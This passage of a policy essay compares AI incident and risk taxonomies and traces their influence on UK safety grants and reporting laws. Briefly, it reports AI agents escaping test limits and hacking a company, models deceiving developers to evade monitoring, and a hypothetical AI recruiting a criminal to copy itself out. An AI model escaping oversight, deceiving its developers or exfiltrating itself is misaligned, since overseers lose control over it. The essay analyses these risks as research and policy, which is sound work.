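| Failure of human oversight | People working with a system miss its errors or do not overrule it | Human supervisor, system designer and surrounding institution | Better interfaces, and research on cognitive biases |
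| Integration harm | A working system causes side effects in an unsuitable setting | Deployer | Impact assessments before deployment, with the people affected |

For misuse and attacks, developers again have to install the controls, which make the model somewhat less useful for everyone. A filter that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably also block some legitimate emails, because the model cannot reliably infer the sender's intent.

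The supervisor isn't always the right target when human oversight fails, either. One of Hoffmann's examples is NarxCare, which scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker stresses that doctors should make the final decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores, and some patients in pain go without medication they need. Training doctors would do little to reduce that fear, which comes partly from state law.

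Classifying a harm as integration harm depends on a judgement about intent. Starbucks introduced scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted customer numbers. The software worked as intended but left employees with short notice and unpredictable incomes. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause hardship. Where the evidence about intent is unclear, the study assumes that harm was unintentional. This is a reasonable rule for an outside researcher, but it moves some doubtful cases from harm by design to integration harm, which changes the recommended measure from a possible ban to an impact assessment.

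In the random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved AI failure, more than any other mechanism. An incident could count under several mechanisms. Hoffmann takes the figure as a sign that organisations still deploy AI for jobs it cannot do reliably. Hoffmann also warns that journalists probably under-report integration harm compared with misuse, because misuse makes more striking news.

### The 48 incidents that could be misuse or harm by design

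In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused a model or built one to do harm, because the reports contained too little information about the system. If a fake nude image of a schoolgirl circulates, a classmate may have bypassed the rules of a general image generator or used an app made to produce such images. The classmate intended harm in both cases, but the developer intended it only in the second.

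If most of the 48 were misuse, the money might go to safeguards at companies that make general-purpose models. If most were harm by design, those safeguards wouldn't address the problem, and it would be better to fund investigators who can find and shut down the makers of harmful apps. The uncertain cases make up 24% of the sample, so resolving them could change the priorities considerably. Hoffmann concludes that incident tracking needs investment before resources can be allocated properly.

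Even with complete information, an investigator would sometimes have to decide whether a category refers to the developer of an app or the developer of the model it runs on. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that whenever they could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The app's maker designed it for harm but built it on a model that another developer had released for general purposes. This is harm by design if "the system" means the app, and misuse if it means the underlying model.

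### The 499 generative AI incidents

Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which such a system was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident for the harms, the people affected and every "failure mode" that contributed, a term that here includes what people do with a system.

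| Stage | Total | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198; undisclosed or unwelcome use 80; improper use 23; contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (hallucination) 56; failure to meet users' expectations 36; weakness against adversarial prompts 19; failed safety guardrails 13; failed commonsense reasoning 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use 86; poor training data 25; resource demands 3 |
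| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6; poor information about the model's limits 3 |

Most of the incidents involved a problem of use, but most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. Those harmed included the subjects of deepfakes, companies that fraudsters deceived by imitating their executives' voices, and magazines swamped with machine-written submissions. When users were harmed, hallucination was the most common failure mode. Li and colleagues see the harm to non-users as a breakdown of accountability, because the people who choose to use generative AI get the benefits while others bear most of the risk. They argue that developers rarely have an incentive to protect non-users, so regulators or other external bodies probably have to provide one. On this view, developers have duties even when the cause of an incident is attributed to users.

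The coding rule may also have favoured use as the cause. The researchers looked for the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which in a deepfake scam is the scammer's action rather than the developer's earlier decision to release the model without restrictions. Because they were coded by proximate cause, the 301 incidents may be a poor guide to prevention. The preprint says that use-related issues "caused" most incidents, but the published version says only that most were "associated with" use-related failures and calls the analysis "strictly correlative".

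Beyond-scope use hardly appears. The nearest class, improper use, covers people who rely on AI for work that needs a professional licence or has to meet industry standards, and who don't check the output properly. The clinic's nurse would fit this class, but it contains only 23 incidents, and Li and colleagues suspect that people often hide unapproved use at work. The count is also low partly because the errors of nurses who use chatbots rarely reach the newspapers, and a health ministry that took it literally would spend almost nothing on training nurses.

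Many of the improper uses also involved a technical failure. When lawyers filed court papers with citations that a chatbot had invented, the researchers recorded both hallucination and improper use, because either a more reliable chatbot or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm. Counting causes doesn't show which fix would be cheaper.

The preprint by Li and colleagues recommends teaching the public basic facts about AI, reconsidering how the law treats open-source models, and tracking or detecting synthetic content. The teaching is aimed mainly at improper use, which accounts for 23 incidents, whereas the scammers behind many of the 198 malicious uses already know what their tools can do. Even for improper use the evidence is mixed, since Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted its recommendations too much and made less accurate decisions.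 The other two proposals better match the distribution of incidents. Meta partly funded the study, but the call for scrutiny of open models does little to favour the company, which has released several.

### Why the leading cause changes

The leading cause is AI failure in Hoffmann's count and malicious use in the count by Li and colleagues. The AI Incident Database also displays classifications of its incidents contributed by outside groups, who remain responsible for their taxonomies, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. One taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records technical failures, so it could never show misuse as the leading cause. Another applies the MIT repository's categories, and in July 2026 it covered 988 incidents.

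| Coding | Incidents | Leading class | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, by mechanism | 200 | AI failure, 89 | Undecided between misuse and harm by design, 48 |
| Li and colleagues, by failure mode | 499 | Malicious use, 198 | Problematic data collection and use, 86 |
| AI Incident Database, MIT domains | 988 | Malicious actors and misuse, 283 | System safety, failures and limitations, 261 |
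| Same, MIT subdomains | 988 | Lack of capability or robustness, 253 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 193 |
| Same, by entity | 988 | AI, 699 | Human, 281 |
| Same, by intent | 988 | Unintentional, 560 | Intentional, 416 |

The last four rows come from a single coding of the same incidents, so the sample, the year and the type of AI cannot explain the differences between them. Misuse leads among the broad domains because it combines fraud with disinformation, cyberattacks and other malicious acts. When it is split into subdomains, it falls behind unreliable systems. The entity and intent rows show that 416 incidents are intentional, but only 281 have a human cause and 8 have "other", so at least 127 must describe an AI system as intentionally causing harm. The MIT definition of intent allows this, although an AI system cannot be billed.

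The boundaries between classes matter as much as their number. Hoffmann counts biased output as AI failure, while the MIT scheme has separate domains for discrimination and toxicity (219 incidents) and misinformation (109). If coders moved 23 of those 328 incidents to system failures, that domain would be larger than misuse. AI failure makes up 44.5% of Hoffmann's sample, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, against 26% for system failures in the MIT coding, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The definitions probably account for much of it, as does Hoffmann's decision to allow several mechanisms per incident.

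The type of AI also has an effect. Li and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most harms were not malicious and mostly affected the user. They attribute the difference to generative AI. Their data partly support this, because hallucination was a common problem in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the leading problem in those that produce images, video or audio. But the earlier analysis also used different categories and had language models do the coding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of AI.

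The year is even harder to separate from the technology. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which follows the same database over time, shows that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the shares with intentional and human causes have risen. Over much of the same period, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images grew to around half of all those reported. A funder who consulted the database in 2021 would have seen a stronger case for reliability research than one who consulted it today. A falling share does not mean that unreliable systems are doing less harm, since their incidents could be increasing while fraud increases faster.

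The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Malicious actors are still the most common cause, followed by system failures. The initiative's *Incident Overview* classifies about half of incidents as intentional, compared with 42% of the 988 incidents. A language model assigns these classes. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. Every model agreed with the experts' final causal classifications more often than the two experts had initially agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a very small sample, and moving just 12 incidents from misuse to system failure would erase misuse's narrow lead in the 988-incident coding.

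The same update reports that the *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used the tracker to describe trends in AI incidents. The counts therefore reach influential readers, but neither citation shows that a funder changed its priorities.

### The English-test case under several schemes

A British immigration case shows what these differences mean for a single incident. Immigrants can prove their knowledge of English with TOEIC, a test run by the testing organisation ETS. According to Hoffmann, ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who took the test for others, by looking for the same voice on several recordings. If the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated the result.

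Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. ETS passed the list of invalid tests to the UK government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

The overall flag rate of 97% should have caused alarm. If a fifth of the candidates had cheated and the software had caught all of them, it would also have had to flag about 96% of the honest candidates to reach that rate. Even if half had cheated, it would have flagged 94% of the honest ones. Unless nearly everybody was cheating, a flag was almost no evidence of cheating. Reviewers watching one recording at a time might not have noticed this, but anyone who looked at the total could have.

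Hoffmann calls the software flawed but presents the case as a failure of human oversight. The likely explanations are automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. Other labels would also fit, including one from *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents that records causes and responsible entities separately. It traces many of the incidents to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. Except in the first row, the table below applies each scheme's definitions to the case for illustration.

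| Scheme | Possible code | Who appears responsible | Measure favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Failure of human oversight | The reviewers, and ETS for how it organised their work | Checks on overall results; research on cognitive bias |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | The software's developer, and ETS as deployer | Accuracy tests; appeals with human review |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human, unintentional, post-deployment | Depends on how the source words it | Technical standards or staff training |
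| Li and colleagues, by analogy | Improper use | The reviewers, as users | Education about AI's limits |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | Poor organisational decision | ETS or the government | Stronger governance and disclosure |

(Li and colleagues would exclude the case itself, because voice recognition software is not generative AI.)

The government is difficult to place in most of these schemes. It did not build or operate the software, and it received only a list of names. Yet it decided how much proof it needed before cancelling a visa, and that decision allowed a doubtful test result to lead to deportation. Only the label for organisational decisions comfortably includes the government. Integration harm could also describe the case, since the software's output became part of an immigration system that could not tolerate so many errors. But that label applies only when the software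 worked as intended, which Hoffmann's account contradicts.

The measures would also help different people. Better training for reviewers might protect future candidates, but those who had already lost their visas needed a way to appeal. Appeals are among Hoffmann's recommendations for AI failure, so a government that used only the study's first label could miss the measure that mattered most to them.

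### Causes in official reporting rules

Much of the information missing from press reports is in company files, and companies seldom volunteer it. The AI Incident Database has sought official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents, and most of these responses recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or others. When company representatives did answer journalists or regulators, they often blamed a third party or the user. For example, after a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said customers could have tailored it to their own practice.

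Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The developer was also the deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody could identify either party, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of incidents with responses. Families, schools and lawmakers seem to have acted in these cases because there was no one to hold accountable. Only 48 incidents had responses, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that people will act on a cause even when it doesn't identify a responsible party.

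Official rules could require companies to disclose causes, but the main ones define incidents without separating misuse from failure. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as a death. The provider of a high-risk system must report the incident after establishing a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The duty to report therefore depends on whether the system contributed, and the provider does not have to choose between misuse and failure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published a common reporting framework in 2025, defines an incident as harm resulting from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. That definition covers the three main causal categories without separating them.

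California comes closer to making causal categories part of a legal duty. Its 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or from loss of control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The developer must explain why the incident qualifies, which means giving at least part of the cause. A 2024 Colorado law, described in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), required developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination. That duty depended on the type of harm, regardless of its cause.

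Hoffmann wants mandatory reports with details of the system involved, which could resolve many of the 48 uncertain cases. But a company that fills in the form has an interest in what it reports, just as the chatbot's developer would have in the clinic's case. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a standard classification and a public agency to investigate incidents and recommend safety measures. Aviation already works roughly this way, with specialist investigators rather than airlines or manufacturers deciding why an aircraft crashed.

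## The International AI Safety Report and British research grants

The International AI Safety Report has a closer link to public money than the MIT repository or the incident databases, whose maintainers do not decide what governments fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, helps produce the report and awards grants for research on AI risks. The report sorts those risks into three causal classes, so the institute's grants are a good place to look for evidence that a category influenced funding.

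World leaders asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report covers only general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations, so it can affect budgets only through the officials who read it.

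### The three classes in the 2026 edition

Malicious use is misuse in the strict sense. Malfunctions combine two quite different problems. One is unreliability, such as made-up information, faulty code or misleading advice. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is a matter of size rather than cause.)

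| Class | Risks in the 2026 edition | Measures that apply | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Tests of dangerous abilities; safeguards against harmful requests | Developers |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output; loss of control | Techniques that reduce failure rates; tests before release; monitoring | Developers |
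| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; weaker human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them | Helping society to absorb shocks and recover from them | Governments and other institutions |

The last two columns are an inference. Chin listed measures for each cause, but Bengio and colleagues arrange their risk management chapter by type of measure, and many measures apply to more than one class. Incident reports, for example, could reveal both fraud and faulty code.

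The executive summary assigns most tasks to developers and hardly any to deployers or users. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers lose much of their control over a model when they release its weights for anyone to download, since they cannot recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The summary mentions governments mainly as turning some voluntary practices into law and preparing for shocks.

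Systemic risks are the least clearly tied to a remedy. The summary's examples of resilience measures are stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. These would help against cyberattacks and deepfakes, which the report classes as malicious use, but would do little for a writer who has lost work to a chatbot.

The International AI Safety Report has no separate class for beyond-scope use. The clinic's overdose would probably count as a malfunction, because the chatbot gave misleading advice. But the nurse also trusted the answer without checking it, and the report discusses this "automation bias" under human autonomy, which it classes as a systemic risk.

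### Where the classes came from and who adopted them

An interim version of the report, published on 17 May 2024 shortly before an AI summit in Seoul, used the same three classes, and the first full edition kept them in January 2025. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had made a similar division in a 2019 article in the online publication Lawfare, which discussed accidents, misuse and structural risks. Dafoe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, but that does not show that the report took its classes from the article.

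The 2026 edition keeps the class names from the 2025 edition but changes what they cover. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. The systemic class had seven risks in the 2025 edition, according to the summary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and has two in the 2026 edition. Only the effect on jobs appears in both lists. A pledge to fund work on "systemic risks" would therefore have covered much more in 2025 than in 2026.

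The California report is the clearest case of a policy document adopting the classes. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024 after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on AI safety. Bommasani and colleagues take the names of all three classes from the 2025 edition and define each one. Their definition of malfunctions covers harm that arises when people without malicious aims use models "as intended". The clinic's nurse had no malicious aim, but the developer's terms forbade medical dosing, so this definition arguably excludes the overdose. A legal summary of the 2026 edition, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as AI systems that fail or "operate outside intended parameters". That definition would include the overdose because it depends on the system's behavior rather than the user's.

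The classes seem to have had little effect on what California's experts proposed. Their main proposals are greater transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events. They justify these by the shortage of evidence about AI, which affects all three classes. They also list job disruption and environmental damage as systemic risks, although they say their report does not cover AI's effects on work or the environment.

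The adoption was not entirely independent, either. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers in California, later joined the writing group for the 2026 international report, and Bengio reviewed one of their drafts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* repeats the three classes only to summarise the international report's findings.

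### Three British grant programmes

The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has run three main grant programmes.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Total | £4 million in the first phase, out of a planned £8.5 million | £5 million | Over £15 million at launch; over £27 million by February 2026 |
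| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Recipients | 20 projects, with UK-based lead organisations | Universities and non-profits in any country | 60 projects in eight countries; start-ups and independent teams could also apply |
| Closest class | Systemic risks, loosely | All three | Malfunctions, specifically loss of control |

The AI Safety Institute announced the systemic grants at the Seoul summit. Its notice, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), explains that the institute had so far concentrated on how models "could be misused or cause inadvertent harm", and argues that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. This is very close to the report's scheme. The institute had worked on malicious use and malfunctions, and wanted to fund work on the remaining class, systemic risks.

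But the AI Security Institute gave "systemic" a different meaning. Its call for proposals, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, covers risks and remedies "beyond the capabilities of individual models". For example, the institute already tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the new programme would look for weaknesses in the infrastructure under attack. Bengio and colleagues would class both problems as malicious use, because a person intends the harm. The institute's call defines systemic work by where someone could intervene, rather than by how the harm comes about, as the report's classes do.

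The awards were correspondingly mixed. There were more than 300 applicants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. External reviewers shortlisted 82 bids, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute chose the winners. Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, and the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and the company Newtons Tree lead the others. A project at Queen Mary University of London on risks in the workplace fits the systemic class well. The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation during security incidents is about malicious use, and an Oxford project on how AI systems should make hard choices is closer to malfunctions. Newtons Tree's project, on how language models are integrated and overseen in clinical work, is the closest to the overdose. Two others deal with privacy, which the international report treated as a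 systemic risk in 2025 and left out in 2026.

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, which announced the next programme, emphasised national security and misuse. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priorities that were broader: safeguards against misuse, methods of controlling AI systems, alignment of AI with human intentions, and resilience of systems and infrastructure. The safeguards match malicious use, control and alignment match malfunctions, and resilience roughly matches systemic risks. The government's announcement also warned that "failures or misuse could cause systemic disruptions" in finance, health care and energy. Here "systemic" describes a result of malfunctions or malicious use rather than a separate cause.

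The Alignment Project has the narrowest aim. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Researchers can look for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or ways to design systems that do not attempt them.

The reported figures of £27 million and 60 projects are correct, but the sources differ on what the £27 million covers. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and gave £27 million as the total funding available, with another round to follow that summer. A later version of the institute's project website, *The Alignment Project*, states that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants would then average about £450,000, which is plausible given the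 maximum of £1 million.

### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these fall under malicious use. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

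The same release states that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek notes that its aim in 2023 was to "explore all the risks". A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* feared that the narrower remit would leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) responded to this kind of concern in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, listing other work in his department, including a competition to fund solutions to bias.

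Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The new team and the explicit exclusion seem to contradict this, but it may be true of much of the existing research. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

The report's classes do not explain which risks the institute kept working on and which it dropped. The 2025 edition counted both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, but the institute excluded bias and continued to work on loss of control. Kyle's letter describes the remaining risks as the "most serious" and emphasises national security, which suggests that ministers chose risks by severity and type of victim. A year later, the international report also dropped bias, but it would be wrong to conclude that the institute caused this, since Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content and consulted widely.

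Kyle cited the 2025 report in the letter to argue that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people, which helped explain why an institute for "security" should study loss of control. He did not mention systemic risks. Since he wrote the letter after announcing the new remit, the citation is better evidence of how he defended the decision than of how he reached it.

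The criminal misuse team is a more promising case of a category coming before a remedy. When the institute was hiring for the team in July 2025, it had divided the work into risk modelling, technical research and interventions but had not yet decided what the interventions would be, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The government named a problem and hired people to find solutions, whereas Kingdon's account would lead us to expect people with a ready-made solution to look for a problem. However, the category was crime, which the Home Office would have cared about even without a taxonomy of AI risks.

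Budget figures would show how far the emphasis on misuse went beyond the press release. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, but its account of its resources does not divide either figure by research area. The best substitute is its research agenda. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a law firm's summary, lists six areas:

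- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, including its misuse
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including their misuse
- societal resilience
- human influence

Four of the six areas are at least partly about misuse, and none is about the ordinary errors that led to the clinic's overdose. But the list is a poor guide to spending, because one large team could cost more than several small ones. The grants suggest different priorities from the new name. The largest of the three programmes funds research on AI systems that misbehave without a malicious user, and it opened less than six months after ministers emphasised crime.

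### The order of events

The table sets the changes in categories beside the grants.

| Date | Categories | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report uses the three classes | |
| 22 May 2024 | | Institute publishes its notice of the systemic grants |
| 15 October 2024 | | Systemic grants open |
| January 2025 | First full report | |
| 5 February 2025 | | Planned start of the systemic grants |
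| 14 February 2025 | Institute becomes "Security", adds criminal misuse and excludes bias | |
| 5 March 2025 | | Challenge Fund opens |
| 30 July 2025 | | Alignment Project opens |
| February 2026 | Second report, without bias, privacy, copyright or the environment | First 60 alignment grants |
| August 2026 | | Website describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely |

The classes were published before all three calls, but only five days before the call for systemic grants. An £8.5 million programme takes longer than that to plan, so the published interim report cannot have inspired it. The institute's staff may have known the classes earlier, and they now make up nine of the 14 members of the secretariat for the report's 2026 edition. Influence could have run in both directions, since colleagues could have developed the classes and the grants from the same discussions.

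Citations provide almost no evidence that the International AI Safety Report steered the grants. The notice of the systemic grants does not mention the report, and none of the eight footnotes in the call that followed cite it. The footnotes refer to research on how people and institutions shape the effects of technology, and to work on system safety, an engineering approach that looks for hazards in a whole system rather than in one part. That research is a more likely source of the institute's use of "systemic". The government's announcements of the Challenge Fund and of the 60 alignment grants do not mention the report either.

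The systemic grants are stronger evidence that a category decided who could get money. Applicants had to address a problem in systemic AI safety or improve understanding of it, so a bid that only proposed to test a model for dangerous abilities should have failed. The rule was loose enough to admit projects on disinformation and decision theory, but it still gave researchers a reason to look beyond the model. The Challenge Fund was more open. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, proposals outside the priority areas were welcome as long as they were relevant to safe and secure AI.

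### Growth, co-funders and available expertise

The government's most consistent explanation for the grants is economic. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the systemic grants would increase public confidence in AI and so help the economy to grow. The government made nearly the same argument when it announced the Challenge Fund and the alignment grants. Economic growth may well explain why ministers agreed to pay for safety research, but a reason given for all the grants cannot explain why the money went to systemic safety in 2024 and to alignment in 2025.

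Other political priorities could explain some of the change. The emphasis on crime and national security in early 2025 fits with the announcement being made at a security conference. The systemic grants are harder to attribute to one government's preferences, because a Conservative government announced them and its Labour successor opened them for applications.

The Alignment Project also depends on outside funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AI companies have an obvious interest in alignment research, because a model that does what its developer intends is a better product. They also fund safety research without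 the institute, for instance through the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. They have less reason to pay for studies of job losses. But the project had over £15 million before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so their money can explain its growth but not its original subject. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were founding backers and might have had more influence on the choice of subject.

Foreign public money went to projects in the funder's own country. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to four projects, all in Canada. The researchers work on the initiative's theme, but Canada already had an AI safety programme, which had funded 12 other projects.

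The supply of researchers may matter more than any of this. The first alignment round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that many people already had relevant ideas. The institute organised its research questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and explained that it covered some subjects in more detail largely because of its staff and collaborators' previous work. Several winners brought tools they already used elsewhere. A group that includes economists at Yale and MIT is applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, and a Stanford team is testing a training method that one of its leaders helped develop. Birkland found that measures in aviation security were already "on the shelf", and the same seems to be true here.

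Alignment research also had a major funder before the British programme. Open Philanthropy, a charity, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. This is the nearest thing to a comparison case, because Open Philanthropy had no part in producing the report and had already chosen the same subject. The report's class was therefore not necessary for alignment research to get money, though the report may have helped persuade the British government to fund it too.

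Bengio's roles make that possibility hard to test. He chairs the report, sits on the institute's advisory board and advises the Alignment Project. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit whose project to develop an AI system with less tendency to pursue its own goals won one of the 60 grants. Any agreement between the report and the grants could therefore come from the views of a few well-connected people rather than from the categories. The overlap is not evidence of favouritism, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the bids.

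Events in 2026 are a further reason for doubt. The government had promised a second alignment round for the summer, but by August the project's website described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The report still included loss of control, and *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes how OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked another company. If the category determined the funding, a pause at this time would be surprising. The website gives no reason for it. One possible cause is the new government's decision to disband the institute's parent department, which moved the institute closer to the Prime Minister, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

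The systemic grants are therefore the best candidate for a case in which a category steered funding. The institute identified a gap between categories, announced money to fill it and required applicants to address it, and no company or foreign government is known to have shared the cost. But the institute was probably guided by its own version of "systemic" rather than the report's.

### Who pays under a research grant

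All three programmes pay researchers, so they do not by themselves impose costs on users, deployers or developers. The money comes from taxpayers and from companies and charities that volunteered it. OpenAI donated its £5.6 million and would have owed nothing if it had declined to join. A project on clinical chatbots might produce a good method for catching dosing errors, but the method would be used only if the clinic bought it or the developer built it in, and the grant requires neither to do so.

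The grants are an easy test of the theory that harm categories affect funding, because ministers could support research on malfunctions without deciding whether developers should be liable for them, and research on systemic risks without asking employers to compensate anyone. A category that imposed costs on a company would meet far more resistance.

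## Misuse in US guidance and in developers' research plans

A category costs a developer money when it leads the company to test its models, limit access to them or pay people to watch for abuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for such work. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper covers only "severe harm", meaning harm large enough to affect humanity as a whole. A fatal crash of a self-driving car would not count, because human drivers cause fatal crashes regularly.

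### Google DeepMind's four areas

| Area | What happens | Who means harm | Main measures | Covered in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user | Tests for dangerous abilities, security, limits on access, monitoring | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI system | Better oversight during training, with monitoring and access limits in case training fails | Yes |
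| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | Nobody | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | No single party | New norms and institutions, designed case by case | No |

Intent separates the areas because a malicious person and a malicious AI system call for different defences. A malicious user is outside the company, so the developer can test whether a model could help cause severe harm and, if so, keep such users from accessing that capability. A misaligned system is already inside the company's computers, so the developer tries to train it to pursue the intended goals, partly by using other AI systems to point out flaws that human overseers would miss. In case the training fails, the developer also guards against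 the system as it would against an untrusted employee.

The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Monitoring and access limits help against both malicious users and misaligned systems, and one incident can involve both, for example if an AI system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. The line between misalignment and mistakes is harder to apply because it depends on what the system "knew", which Shah and colleagues define broadly enough to include a bias picked up in training. To classify the clinic's overdose, an investigator would have to ask whether the chatbot in some sense knew that the child's weight was in pounds, and would call the overdose a mistake if it didn't.

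The paper excludes mistakes because severe harm from them seems much less likely. Testing and similar practices have made it very rare for human mistakes to cause severe harm, and Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work about as well for AI. The paper excludes structural risks because a developer has little power over them and each one needs its own solution. Neither exclusion depends on who is to blame. Even if a company accepted full responsibility for its chatbot's dosing errors, they would fall outside the paper's scope, because one sick child is not a severe harm in the paper's sense.

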